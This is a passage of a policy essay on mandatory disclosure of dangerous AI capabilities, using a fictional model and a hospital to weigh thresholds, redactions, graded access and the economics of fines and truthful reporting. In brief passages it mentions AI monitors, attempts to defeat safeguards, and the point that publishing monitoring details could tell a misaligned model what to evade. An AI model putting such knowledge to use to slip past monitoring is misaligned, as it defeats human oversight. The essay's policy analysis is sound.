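Missed dangerous models and false alarms harm different people. If the test misses Corvid, the hospital keeps its old login server, and its patients suffer if someone breaks in. If the test flags a harmless model, the developer pays for unnecessary safeguards and may lose customers. False alarms also harm defenders. The model may refuse to help a security team look for flaws in the team's own systems, and the hospital may spend its one free afternoon reading about a harmless model. A developer that sets the threshold for its own models bears most of the harm from false alarms and little of the harm from misses, so it has an incentive to set the threshold higher than the hospital would.

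OpenAI faced a similar choice with the monitor that checks requests to GPT-5.3-Codex, and it accepted many false alarms in order to catch more dangerous requests. On a set of difficult user prompts, the monitor caught 77.8 percent of the dangerous ones, but only 37.1 percent of the prompts it flagged were dangerous. OpenAI acknowledged that so many false alarms can delay the discovery of real attackers, because reviewers have to search through them. Regulators would also have to search through many false alarms if dangerous models were rarer. If only one of the 20 models were dangerous, their original test would flag on average 0.8 dangerous models and 1.9 harmless ones, so about seven flags in ten would be wrong.

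The right threshold for flagging a model therefore depends on what happens after it is flagged. If the only consequence is a public note that the developer cannot rule out severe cyber ability, a false alarm does little harm and the threshold should be low. OpenAI's August announcement about Astra was a warning of this kind. If a flag stops a training run, a false alarm could cost the developer a lot of money, and it is reasonable to require stronger evidence unless the possible harm is also far greater.

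A law could therefore set a lower threshold for disclosure than for restrictions. Developers would have less reason to dispute a label that did not automatically trigger the expensive duties, and the hospital would not have to wait for a dispute about safeguards to end before replacing its server.

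## What disclosures leave out

Even if a developer rates Corvid correctly, the hospital may not get the information it needs. The law may not require the developer to disclose it, or may allow the developer to redact it. The developer may also publish late or not at all, or may not have the information itself. The remedy depends on the cause. A legislature can require developers to disclose more, and a court can punish a developer for failing to publish, but neither can make a developer report an ability that nobody has discovered.

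### Gaps in the legal duties

California and New York make large developers publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, so the definition of catastrophic risk limits what the hospital can expect to read. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines it as the risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than a billion dollars of damage. The model must also contribute in one of a few ways, such as by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A cyber attack also qualifies, but only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

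The definition therefore covers a model that helps a terrorist make nerve gas, but not one that helps a criminal break into a server if the criminal directs each step. The damage limit also applies to each incident separately. If criminals used Corvid 2 against 1,000 hospitals one at a time and did 2 million dollars of damage at each, the total would be 2 billion dollars, but no single incident would come near the limit. Many developers test for these dangers anyway, because their own safety frameworks cover cyber attacks more broadly.

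Incident reporting has a worse gap, because California counts the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". *New York Governor Signs Frontier AI Safety Legislation* (McMurrough, Shapanka and Gweon, 2025) describes the same condition in New York's law. The developer of Corvid 2 would therefore not have to report the September 2027 theft of the model's weights to either state until the theft had killed or injured somebody. The hospital most needs a warning before then, between the theft and the first attack.

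New York could close this gap without a new statute. According to McMurrough and colleagues, DIGIT may add reporting or publication requirements by regulation if they serve the Act's purpose, while California's law gives no agency a similar power.

### Redactions

SB 53 requires a developer that redacts a published document to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and to keep the full text for five years. The clause does not require an official to approve the redaction or receive the removed text.

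A good description of a redaction could itself warn the hospital. Either "results of attacks on remote-login servers, withheld for public safety" or "certain technical results, withheld for public safety" might satisfy the law, but the team would learn which machine to worry about only from the first.

### Missing documents and missing knowledge

Developers do not always publish the documents that the law requires. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group, looked for these summaries and reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* that about a third of those due were missing. Most of the 38 summaries that the group graded received a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. The grades reflect the group's own reading of the Act,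 and the summaries cover training data rather than dangerous capabilities. Developers may also have a particular reason to withhold information about training data, since *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) points out that a full summary could expose them to copyright or privacy claims.

In other cases, a disclosure omits a risk because the developer never looked for it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the twelve companies it assessed scored near zero on commitments to search for previously unknown risks. The companies concentrated on categories they had chosen in advance, such as biological weapons and cyber attacks.

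If Corvid's report never mentions hospital scanners, a reader cannot tell whether the developer attacked some and failed, attacked some and removed the result, or never tried. SB 53 does not require developers to list what they left untested, though a "Not tested" row like the one on Corvid's specimen label would take a few minutes to write.

### Measuring completeness

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about their main models and business practices. Companies could report on themselves, and the researchers gathered the information for six companies by hand. The average score was about 41, with IBM highest at 95 and xAI and Midjourney lowest at 14.

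The average had been 58 a year earlier, but the researchers had since rewritten the indicators and changed the list of companies, so the fall only partly reflects companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Compute was among the subjects companies were most secretive about, so outsiders often cannot work out for themselves whether a model exceeds a legal threshold.

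The index gives credit for openness about many things, including carbon emissions and a company's organisation chart. Only five of its 100 indicators belong to its group on risks, so a company could fail all five and still score 95. Most companies published some risk evaluations, but often with too little detail for an outsider to repeat them.

Stelling and colleagues scored the commitments in AI companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so companies could avoid much of the shortfall with methods that at least one of them already uses. The scores reflect whether a commitment was present, not how good it was or whether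 the company kept it. They also don't measure how dangerous a company's models are. A company with a detailed framework may well endanger more people than one with a thin framework if its model is more capable.

Companies also revise their frameworks, and readers may not notice what has changed. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) examined eight revisions for which the company had published some account of its changes. The accounts failed to identify 64 percent of the 392 material changes, and for 30 percent they did not mention the type of commitment affected. They missed 70 percent of the changes that weakened commitments, compared with 52 percent of those that strengthened them. In one revision, Google DeepMind removed the example of a doubling from a threshold for faster AI research, while announcing that it had sharpened its capability levels. A hospital comparing a new rating with an old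 one could easily miss a change like that.

SB 53 requires companies to justify a material change to their frameworks but not to list each altered commitment. In Zhu's study, companies left 60 percent of changes unidentified in the three revisions completed before the law took effect and 67 percent in the five completed afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show the law's effect, but they give no sign of improvement. Another weakness is that Anthropic's Claude models helped code the changes and ran all the reliability checks, although Anthropic's framework was in the sample, and no second person coded the changes independently.

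None of these three studies scores the model reports that companies have published under SB 53. Those reports would be hard to compare. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) counted 947 different section names in the model documents it covered, including 97 for information about use. Developers of frontier models also rarely report scores on responsible-AI benchmarks, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

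### Models used inside the company

The public knows least about a model in the months before its release, because internal use does not trigger a public report. Kwon and Casper (2026) add in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that the boundary between exempt research and regulated deployment is blurred. A company could therefore classify a model as a research project even if it does the engineers' daily work. Internal use can still harm outsiders, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

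*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list of what companies should report. It defines an internally deployed model as one that does *privileged tasks*, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining the company's core infrastructure. Other researchers count only models that nobody outside the company can use. On that narrower definition, Corvid 2 would stop being an internal model on the day of its release, even if it kept its access to the company's training systems.

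The table lists the four categories of information that Charnock and colleagues propose. The last column is an estimate because California and New York require a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use without specifying what the summary must contain.

| Category | Examples | Benefit of disclosure | Risk of disclosure | Would the quarterly summary cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
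| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones; scores on AI research tasks; share of internal computing they use | Outsiders see sudden advances, and how fast AI research is becoming automated | Rivals learn the company's strategy and may speed up | Dangerous abilities, probably; computing share, probably not |
| Usage | Tasks; how long models work without human steering; share of changes to training systems that experts review | Outsiders can judge how far an error or sabotage might spread | Rivals learn how the company works; weak oversight attracts criticism | Only where the risk assessment discusses it |
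| Safety mitigations | Monitoring, human approval, attempts to defeat the safeguards | Outside experts can find weaknesses | Attackers, or a misaligned model, learn what to evade | Probably, in outline |
| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; how the company responds to incidents | Outsiders can judge the danger from insiders | Embarrassment; companies may avoid examining themselves | Partly; the published framework covers some of it |

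The summaries would help the hospital least in the first category. The legal definition of catastrophic risk excludes attacks directed by a person, so a developer could submit a complete summary without mentioning that Corvid 2 is very good at helping human hackers, and neither the hospital nor DIGIT would know.

Charnock and colleagues select four disclosures that they think would bring large benefits with minor drawbacks. A developer would report which worrying behaviours it monitors for and how it would respond, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models, what safeguards it uses, and what share of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews. The hospital could use only the comparison of abilities. Such a disclosure is feasible, since Anthropic disclosed a large advance in its Mythos model's cyber ability before releasing the model.

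They propose that companies report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. For Corvid 2, that could mean a report in May 2027 rather than at the end of July. They also suggest that companies base public reports on the confidential summaries they must already give the states, with sensitive parts removed. This would take little extra work, and the hospital could read a report months before the release.

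Their most troubling objection to their own proposal is that a company that must publish what it finds out about itself has a reason not to investigate. Charnock and colleagues would remove some of the embarrassment by letting outside reviewers keep such findings confidential, but the company would still have to let the reviewers in.

### The case for withholding

Companies and officials have three main reasons to keep parts of a report secret. The simplest is to protect trade secrets. If a report revealed a training method, a rival could copy it, and the developer would lose the return on its research. But the hospital needs to know what the model can do, not how it was trained. A company that advertises Corvid's skill at finding software flaws cannot reasonably claim that this skill is a secret.

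Security is a better reason to leave details out. A description of how a company monitors Corvid 2, and of which attempts to fool the monitor succeeded, would help a thief or a dishonest employee.

The third reason is that a report can be an *information hazard*, meaning true information that does harm when it spreads. Criminals can learn from a detailed report on Corvid 2 which company to rob, what they would gain, and perhaps which instructions work best. The harm depends heavily on the level of detail and on whether the model is already on sale. Anyone with an account can try out a released model, so hiding the word "severe" from criminals gives the hospital a few extra days at most. But thieves may first learn that an unreleased model exists from a public notice. A working method of attack is dangerous to publish at any time, because an attacker can use it the same afternoon, while a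 hospital may need months to replace a scanner.

A public report can include short warnings, which tend to help defenders more than attackers. It only needs to leave out instructions, which tend to give attackers the advantage.

### One finding for three readers

The usual answer to this problem is *graded access*, which gives different readers different amounts of detail. Charnock and colleagues recommend publishing a high-level report and sending fuller private reports to regulators and trusted testers through the secure channels that auditors already use. Private access has worked at least once. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses that outsiders could not have found from a public summary.

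Suppose that in June 2027 Corvid 2 finds a previously unknown flaw in Gatehouse, an invented remote-login product. Gatehouse's maker expects to have a patch in three weeks. Corvid 2's developer could write up the finding in three ways.

| Reader | What the developer writes |
|---|---|
| The public | Corvid 2 can find and exploit unknown flaws in remote-login servers without expert help. Organisations should replace unsupported servers and limit who can reach the rest. |
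| Vetted defenders | The flaw affects Gatehouse 4.0 to 4.6. Turn off file transfer until the patch arrives. Attempts to use the flaw leave repeated failed transfers in the server's log. |
| The regulator | Corvid 2 succeeded in 6 of 40 attempts, with safeguards off. With safeguards on, it refused 37 of 40 requests. 85 employees can use the version without safeguards. Inspectors can read the full transcripts at the company's office. |

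The public version of a disclosure contains nothing that would help a criminal find the flaw. Defenders get instructions for protecting a server but not for attacking one, although a skilled attacker could work out an attack from them. The regulator learns how dangerous the model is and how many people could misuse it, but does not store the transcripts, so a thief who breaks into its files will not find a working attack there.

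### Those left outside

If the hospital runs Gatehouse 4.2 and is not among the vetted defenders, it spends three weeks exposed to a flaw that better-connected organisations have already dealt with. Its team has read the public warning and could switch off the whole server, but then the doctors on call could not see their patients' scans from home. With the version given to vetted defenders, the team would have known to switch off just one feature.

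Adding the hospital to the group makes a leak more likely. If each member independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking the details, the chance of at least one leak among n members (1 − 0.99^n) is about 18 percent for 20 members and 87 percent for 200. A country has far more than 200 hospitals. One way to reduce this risk is to vet a body that represents many hospitals and let it pass on only the instruction to turn off file transfer. The instruction could still leak, but it reveals much less than the full notice.

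Somebody also has to choose the members. If the developer chooses, it can leave out rivals and critics, and it will probably think of banks and large technology firms before a hospital with a small security team. Hospitals abroad may have no way to apply. Independent researchers cannot check a public warning against evidence they are not allowed to see.

An expiry date on secrecy would reduce these drawbacks. Once defenders have had time to install the patch, the developer could publish the second version. Information about safeguards still in use might have to stay secret longer.

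### Developers and models without a duty

Graded access can only divide up information that a developer has to produce. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold have to produce only the basic model report, and McMurrough and colleagues add that neither California's law nor New York's expressly sets a penalty for them. Developers below the compute threshold don't have to produce a model report.

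The California Legislature recognised this gap in SB 53, which states that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that more legislation may then be needed. For now, the law encourages but does not require developers to report critical safety incidents involving less powerful models. Exempting small firms from a long catastrophic-risk assessment is reasonable. A two-line capability label would be a much lighter burden, though firms would still have to pay for the tests behind it.

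Mandatory disclosure covers open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, if they exceed the threshold, because making a model available for copying counts as deployment. A research laboratory with the right equipment can test such a model itself, so a thin report matters less to it than to a hospital. But developers that release a model's weights do not always document it well. In the transparency index, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open developers, averaged 30. Even a full report describes the model only as it was on release. Somebody who downloads it can modify it the same day so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, and the developer may never find out.

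A small model distilled from Corvid can fall outside all of these duties, as can a cheap modification of it. One of the index's indicators, which gives companies credit for disclosing which other models theirs derive from, suggests a partial remedy. If the seller of a small programming assistant had to disclose that it was trained on Corvid's outputs, the hospital's team would have reason to suspect that the assistant could break into servers too. A legitimate seller might comply, but the criminal group that distilled Corvid for its own use would not.

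## Whether developers have reason to report truthfully

A criminal group has no reason to disclose the model it distilled from Corvid. Corvid's developer is a legitimate company, but a candid report could drive away customers, delay a launch or oblige it to pay for safeguards. The developer also supplies almost everything in the official records about its models, so the accuracy of those records depends heavily on what it would lose by withholding or distorting information.

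### The argument that nobody needs to compel disclosure

Sellers may disclose bad news even when no law requires it, because buyers assume the worst of a silent seller. Two economists made this argument in 1981, Sanford Grossman in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom in *Good News and Bad News*.

Suppose five companies sell similar models that would cause a customer, on average, $1,000, $2,000, $3,000, $4,000 and $5,000 of harm respectively. Customers know these figures but not which model each belongs to. If every company is silent, customers expect $3,000 of harm from each model, so the companies with the $1,000 and $2,000 models gain by publishing their figures. Customers then expect $4,000 of harm from each of the three remaining models, so the company with the $3,000 model publishes too. That raises the expectation for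 the last two to $4,500, so the company with the $4,000 model also publishes. Only the most dangerous model is left, and customers can infer its figure from its maker's silence. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

Unravelling has not happened in AI, as the low scores in the 2025 transparency index show, even though many of the companies' customers are rich firms that could demand answers. Unravelling depends on several assumptions, and the one that fails most badly in AI is that the people who buy the product are the ones it would harm.

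A standard model shows why this matters. In the version that Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, analyse, a customer buys when

v ≥ p + h,

where v is what the product is worth to the customer, p is its price and h is the harm the customer expects to suffer from it. A software company that rents Corvid to repair its own code does not suffer when somebody else uses Corvid to break into a hospital. For that customer h is close to zero whether Corvid's label reads "severe" or is blank, so silence costs the developer nothing. A firm that tests its clients' defences might even prefer the model that is best at breaking in. The hospital would punish silence if it could, but it isn't a customer and has no purchase to withhold.

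Unravelling also requires customers to know that the seller has the information. Suppose that half of the companies in the example never test their models. A silent company may be hiding a bad result or may not have tested, so customers expect about 3.4 thousand dollars of harm from it. Companies that have found 4 or 5 thousand dollars of harm can therefore look safer than they are by staying silent. Polinsky and Shavell make the same point about product risks in general: a firm can benefit from hiding bad news when customers think it may not know the risks.

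Another assumption is that people draw the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested this with a laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, but could not lie. A second player guessed the number. The first player earned more if the guess was high, and the second if it was accurate. If unravelling were complete, the second player would guess 1 after silence. A player who thought silence meant nothing would guess 3.

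The informed players behaved much as the theory predicts, revealing high numbers and hiding low ones. But many of the guessers were not suspicious enough when a number was hidden, at least until they had received repeated feedback. The informed players predicted the guesses accurately on average, and how much they hid was closely related to their predictions.

A hospital gets far less feedback than a player in a laboratory experiment. It may read five model reports a year and never find out which ones left something out. A VoxEU column about this kind of research recommends that policymakers help customers "to understand the sound of silence". For AI, an authority could publish a notice that a developer has given no results for cyber attacks, so that readers treat the gap as a warning. This would help the hospital prepare, though the developer would still lose few sales.

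### What a fine has to outweigh

A law can make silence expensive. Reporting pays, in money alone, when

C < P × F.

C is the developer's cost of reporting, P is the chance that somebody detects a failure to report, and F is the penalty for that failure. Suppose that Corvid 2's developer has grown to $20 billion in annual revenue, which is about $55 million a day or $38,000 a minute.

New York's penalty for failing to register is 1,000 dollars a day, or 365,000 dollars a year, which the developer earns in under ten minutes. It would probably register anyway. The disclosure statement contains names and addresses, and might cost 50,000 dollars in legal work. DIGIT publishes the list of companies that have filed, so anyone can see that a famous one is missing. This puts P, the probability of detection, close to 1, so the expected penalty for a year is larger than the cost of filing.

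The more serious failures have a separate penalty. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026), the Attorney General can seek up to 1 million dollars for a large developer's first violation and up to 3 million for each later one. Violations include failing to publish or send a required document, making a false statement, failing to report an incident, and breaking the company's own safety framework. California's maximum is 1 million dollars per violation, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

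Suppose thieves use a stolen copy of Corvid 2 in an attack that injures patients, so the developer must report the theft under New York law. The developer expects that news of a report would get out and cost it $50 million in contracts, and it estimates a 20 percent chance that somebody would discover a cover-up.

| Penalty for not reporting | Maximum for this developer | Share of annual revenue | Expected penalty at 20% | Chance of detection at which reporting pays |
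|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, first violation | $1 million | 0.005% | $200,000 | None is high enough |
| New York, later violation | $3 million | 0.015% | $600,000 | None is high enough |
| EU | $600 million | 3% | $120 million | Above 8.3% |

New York's fine would not change this developer's decision even if detection were certain. If the developer failed to send four quarterly summaries and a court counted each as a violation, the maximum would still be only $10 million (1 + 3 + 3 + 3), or 0.05 percent of revenue. The European maximum is large enough to change the decision, provided the Commission is willing to impose a fine near it.

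Fines are only part of what a company loses when somebody exposes a cover-up. If the scandal would cost Corvid 2's developer another 300 million dollars in lost customers and lawsuits, its expected loss in New York rises to 0.2 × 301 million, or 60.2 million dollars, and reporting becomes the cheaper choice. Only 200,000 dollars of that expected loss comes from the fine. The law would contribute mainly by making the developer's silence illegal, because customers and journalists judge illegal silence more harshly than silence that is merely embarrassing. The hospital could add little pressure of its own, because section 1427 doesn't give private parties a right to sue over violations. The section also leaves a large developer free to argue in court that somebody else was responsible for the harm.

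The cost of reporting depends on who will read the report. New York exempts incident reports from its public-records law. If the developer fully trusted DIGIT to keep the report secret, C might fall from 50 million dollars to perhaps 500,000 dollars of lawyers' and managers' time. The expected fine of 600,000 dollars for a later violation would then be enough by itself to justify reporting honestly, but the expected fine of 200,000 dollars for a first violation would still be too low. However, secrecy also keeps the report from the hospital. A legislature has to set a much higher penalty to get candid public reports than to get candid confidential ones, and New York has set the same penalty for both.

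The chance of detection varies just as much. Anyone can notice a missing web page, but officials usually can't discover a false sentence in a risk summary without an auditor or an employee who has seen the test results. New York's Attorney General issued an alert in September 2026 urging workers to report dangerous and possibly illegal activity at AI companies, according to Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). In late November, her office was still looking for lawyers to staff its new AI unit. Until it has them, a developer might reasonably estimate P for a false sentence at well below 20 percent.

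The formula leaves out people at the company who would report simply because the law requires it, and there may be many of them. It is more useful for cases where a truthful report would be very expensive and only a few executives know the facts.

### Lower penalties for those who report themselves

An authority can get more reports by raising the fine or, as Kaplow and Shavell (1994) analyse in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, by charging less to those who report their own harmful acts. Suppose a developer that hides a violation has a 20 percent chance of a 600-million-dollar fine, which makes the expected fine 120 million dollars. If the authority offers a fixed fine of 115 million dollars for reporting, the developer does slightly better by reporting, and breaking the rule remains almost as costly as before.

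Kaplow and Shavell identify two advantages of self-reporting. The authority saves money because it does not have to detect people who report themselves, and the offender pays a known sum instead of facing an uncertain penalty. An office as small as DIGIT particularly needs those savings.

Section 1427 contains no such discount. It ties the penalty to the severity of the violation, though the Attorney General may ask for less than the maximum. The omission matters most just after a deadline. If Corvid 2's developer misses the 72-hour limit at noon on Monday, it has broken the law, and reporting on Tuesday would give the state evidence of the violation. A fixed reduction for reports up to ten days late would give the developer a reason to come forward while the hospital can still respond to the theft.

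A penalty discount encourages reporting only by a company that knows it has done something punishable. A company that has been burgled may have broken no rule and still prefer to say nothing. The United States addresses a similar reluctance among pilots by letting them report safety problems to NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot sent the report within ten days. Pilots can be candid partly because NASA does not punish anyone. DIGIT both receives incident reports and can impose the daily penalty for registration failures, so developers may find it harder to see it as neutral.

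### The reward for not knowing

A company that must report what it knows has a reason to learn less. Polinsky and Shavell show how this works when customers do care about the danger. Suppose a developer's model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. The developer would earn a profit of $25 million if customers learned that the model was safe, $9 million if they learned that it was dangerous, and $16 million if nobody knew.

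If the developer must publish the result, it can expect (25 + 9) ÷ 2 = 17 million dollars after a test, so the test is worth 1 million to it. If the developer may hide a bad result, it can expect (25 + 16) ÷ 2 = 20.5 million, so the test is worth 4.5 million. A developer would therefore run a test that costs 2 million dollars only if it could keep a bad result to itself. (Customers would become warier of silent companies, which would make the test worth even more.)

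Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either compulsory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, had favoured compulsory disclosure for sellers, because those who may hide bad news have too much reason to gather information. The argument for voluntary disclosure in the newer paper is that firms which test more will find and publish more good news, which helps someone choosing a medicine. But the hospital needs the bad news, which a voluntary rule never brings out. If Corvid's developer found in a test that Corvid could break into servers and published nothing, the hospital would benefit only if the finding led the developer to add safeguards.

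When a model endangers people other than its customers, a reporting duty can make it even more profitable for the developer not to test. Suppose customers don't care about the result, so the developer's profit is 16 million dollars either way, but a finding of "severe" requires safeguards and a delay that cost it 10 million. If the chance of that finding is one half, testing costs the developer 5 million dollars on average, plus the testers' fees.

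Developers have other reasons to test. Customers will pay for a model that is good at finding software flaws, and a company that doesn't know what its model can do may be the first to be harmed by it. OpenAI built a second, harder cyber test for Astra after the first gave an ambiguous result, though it could have stopped there, and the findings helped to put Astra in its most restrictive category. A company trying to stay ignorant would not have done that. But Stelling and colleagues found few commitments to search for previously unknown risks, which a developer can skip without anyone noticing. The cost and difficulty of such searches may also explain much of this scarcity.

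A duty to test is the obvious remedy, but in practice regulators know too little to specify the tests. Polinsky and Shavell note that compulsory disclosure would not reduce what firms know if a government could regulate testing perfectly. Actual rules leave gaps. American bicycle makers must test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers must test resistance to flame but not whether the smoke is poisonous. Similarly, if a rule required developers to test their models against fully updated servers, the hospital would learn nothing from the results about its scanners.

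New York indirectly requires large developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421 Transparency requirements* requires a large developer to describe in its safety framework how it assesses whether a model has such capabilities. Breaking the framework is a violation, so the developer must run the tests it has promised. But the developer writes the framework itself, so it can promise less testing. Its model report also only has to summarise assessments conducted under the framework. If an engineer informally tested whether Corvid 2 could attack a hospital scanner and found that it could, the developer might not have to include that result. It still could not claim that Corvid 2 was harmless to medical devices, at least if the danger was large enough to count as a catastrophic risk, because the same section forbids materially misleading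 statements about such risks.

The EU's duty is more direct. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of GPAI models with systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour. Developers that fail to do so risk the 3 percent fine.

Regulators could also reverse the incentive by treating any untested model as dangerous. In the last example, a developer that skipped the test would have to buy the safeguards anyway and would make 6 million dollars. A developer that tested would make either 16 million or 6 million with equal probability, an average of 11 million, so the test would be worth 5 million to it. Regulators would have to decide what counted as a convincing test, but they would not have to design one. The drawback is that some harmless models would carry unnecessary safeguards because their developers could not afford to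 test them.

### Reporting too much

Developers can also overstate danger, sometimes out of caution. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out. If "High" sometimes means "possibly High", readers will overestimate some models. For the hospital, this is usually better than understatement, because it could lose a server if a warning is missing, whereas a needless warning only wastes an afternoon.

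Too many warnings do harm, however. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), the economist Előd Takáts argued that a high fine for failing to report suspected money laundering leads banks to report almost everything, which buries the useful reports. New York's fines are too low to have this effect on a large developer. The European maximum fine might have it, if the Commission severely punished failures to report incidents and never objected to reports of trivial ones.

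A more cynical explanation is that reporting a danger advertises the model. A model that can break into a well-defended server sounds powerful, and investors and customers want powerful models. Critics accused OpenAI of this in 2019, when it at first withheld the full version of its text generator GPT-2 as too risky to release. OpenAI published the full model nine months later and reported no strong evidence of misuse.

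Some recent evidence fits the charge that developers exaggerate how dangerous their models are. OpenAI offers approved defenders the same capabilities that earn a model a severe cyber rating. In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.3-Codex solved none of the multi-stage attack challenges, which suggests that its rating may have been too high. Companies may also exaggerate ability in general, since Z.ai judged GLM-5.2 to be more capable than CAISI did.

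The evidence against the idea that developers exaggerate danger for publicity is stronger for the highest ratings. A Critical rating can halt OpenAI's development of a model, so using one as advertising could hurt the company. Anthropic did not give Mythos 5 the more dramatic rating, because it judged that the model fell short of CB-2. OpenAI's models also broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a real company that had not agreed to take part in a publicity effort. A claim of danger can be sincere and still help sales, so the motive matters less to the hospital than whether the claim is true.

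A danger label is most credible when carrying it costs a developer more than a false label would earn. Developers would have little reason to resist a label with no expensive duties attached, but a mediocre developer could also label its model "severe" to promote it, at little expense. New York's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk should cover exaggeration as well as concealment. However, it exempts statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, which protects honest caution but would probably protect much salesmanship too. A required test result beside the danger level, such as "7 of 20 servers", would be harder to inflate.

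### How well companies comply elsewhere

Other industries have reported on themselves for decades, and researchers have measured how well they do it. American law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to post results on a public register within a year of finishing. *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported 41 percent of them on time and 64 percent at all. The government could have fined sponsors that failed to comply more than $10,000 a day, but it had not fined anyone.

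The largest AI developers will probably do better than that average. In the study, companies complied more often than universities, and sponsors with many trials complied far more often than those with few, presumably because they had staff responsible for compliance. The few companies that New York's register covers also have large legal departments.

Missing results are harder to detect in AI than in clinical trials. Sponsors register a trial before they know its results, so DeVito and colleagues could count the missing ones. Nobody outside an AI company has a list of the tests it has started. If developers had to register each dangerous-capability test in advance, giving only a date and a type of harm, outsiders could count the tests whose results never appeared.

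The trial study measured whether sponsors reported, not whether they reported truthfully. There is evidence on truthfulness from the Toxics Release Inventory, which has required American factories since the late 1980s to publish how much of certain chemicals they release. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), De Marchi and Hamilton compared factories' figures with readings from government air monitors. The monitors did not always show the large falls in pollution that factories had reported. For lead and nitric acid, the first digits of the reported figures also did not follow the pattern the researchers expected of genuine measurements, which suggested inaccurate reporting.

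Factories had a motive to understate their releases. Hamilton found in *Pollution as News* (1995) that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the government first published the figures. Publicity can therefore hurt a company more than a small fine, but it puts honest companies at a disadvantage unless someone can catch the dishonest ones. Many factories estimate their releases, so some errors were probably innocent, as some errors in AI testing will be.

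The evidence on AI is more limited but suggests the same thing. The AI Accountability Lab found many training-data summaries missing, and Zhu found that companies' accounts of their revised safety frameworks left out weakened commitments more often than strengthened ones. Neither study measured whether developers tell the truth about dangerous capabilities. Researchers could question the factories' figures because pollution reaches monitors the factories do not control, whereas a model that a developer uses only in-house may leave no trace outside.

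## How outsiders can check a report

Nuclear inspectors ask two questions about a state's declarations, and both apply to a developer's report on Corvid. Training slides from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) call them correctness and completeness. *Correctness* concerns whether all the material a state has declared is still in peaceful use, and *completeness* concerns whether the state has material it never declared.

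### Why completeness is harder to check

Before 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) looked mainly at declared material, and they missed a secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. According to a US Department of Energy timeline (2021), the agency uncovered the programme that year, and in 1995 its board reaffirmed that inspections should check whether states' declarations are both correct and complete. In May 1997 the board approved a model protocol, which the IAEA describes as the result of a long effort to improve its detection of clandestine activities. States that accept the protocol give inspectors more information and let them visit more places.

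To check correctness, an inspector works through a list. If Corvid's developer declares that Corvid broke into 7 of 20 servers, a tester can set up 20 servers and try. If a regulator suspects the developer of hiding a second model, there is no list, and a search that finds nothing proves little. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a hidden model, and a search would find one half the time. After an unsuccessful search, the chance is still

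(0.1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 5.3 percent.

Nuclear inspectors have this difficulty even with legal powers that no AI regulator has. Nuclear Engineering International reports that in one recent year 136 states had both a comprehensive inspection agreement and the additional protocol. The International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that 74 of them were using all their nuclear material peacefully. It had not finished evaluating whether the other 62 had undeclared material or activities.

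Outsiders can check whether a report is complete much more easily when someone other than the developer has made a second list to compare it with. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) could estimate that 20 models lacked a training-data summary because those models were on the market, where anyone could count them. Nobody outside the companies has a list of the models that developers use only in-house.

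### Repeating the tests

The most direct way to check whether a reported result is correct is to run the test again. Government institutes such as CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute do this with public money rather than the developer's, but they need the developer's permission unless the model's weights are public. Their results sometimes differ from the developer's. For example, CAISI rated GLM-5.2 lower than its developer had.

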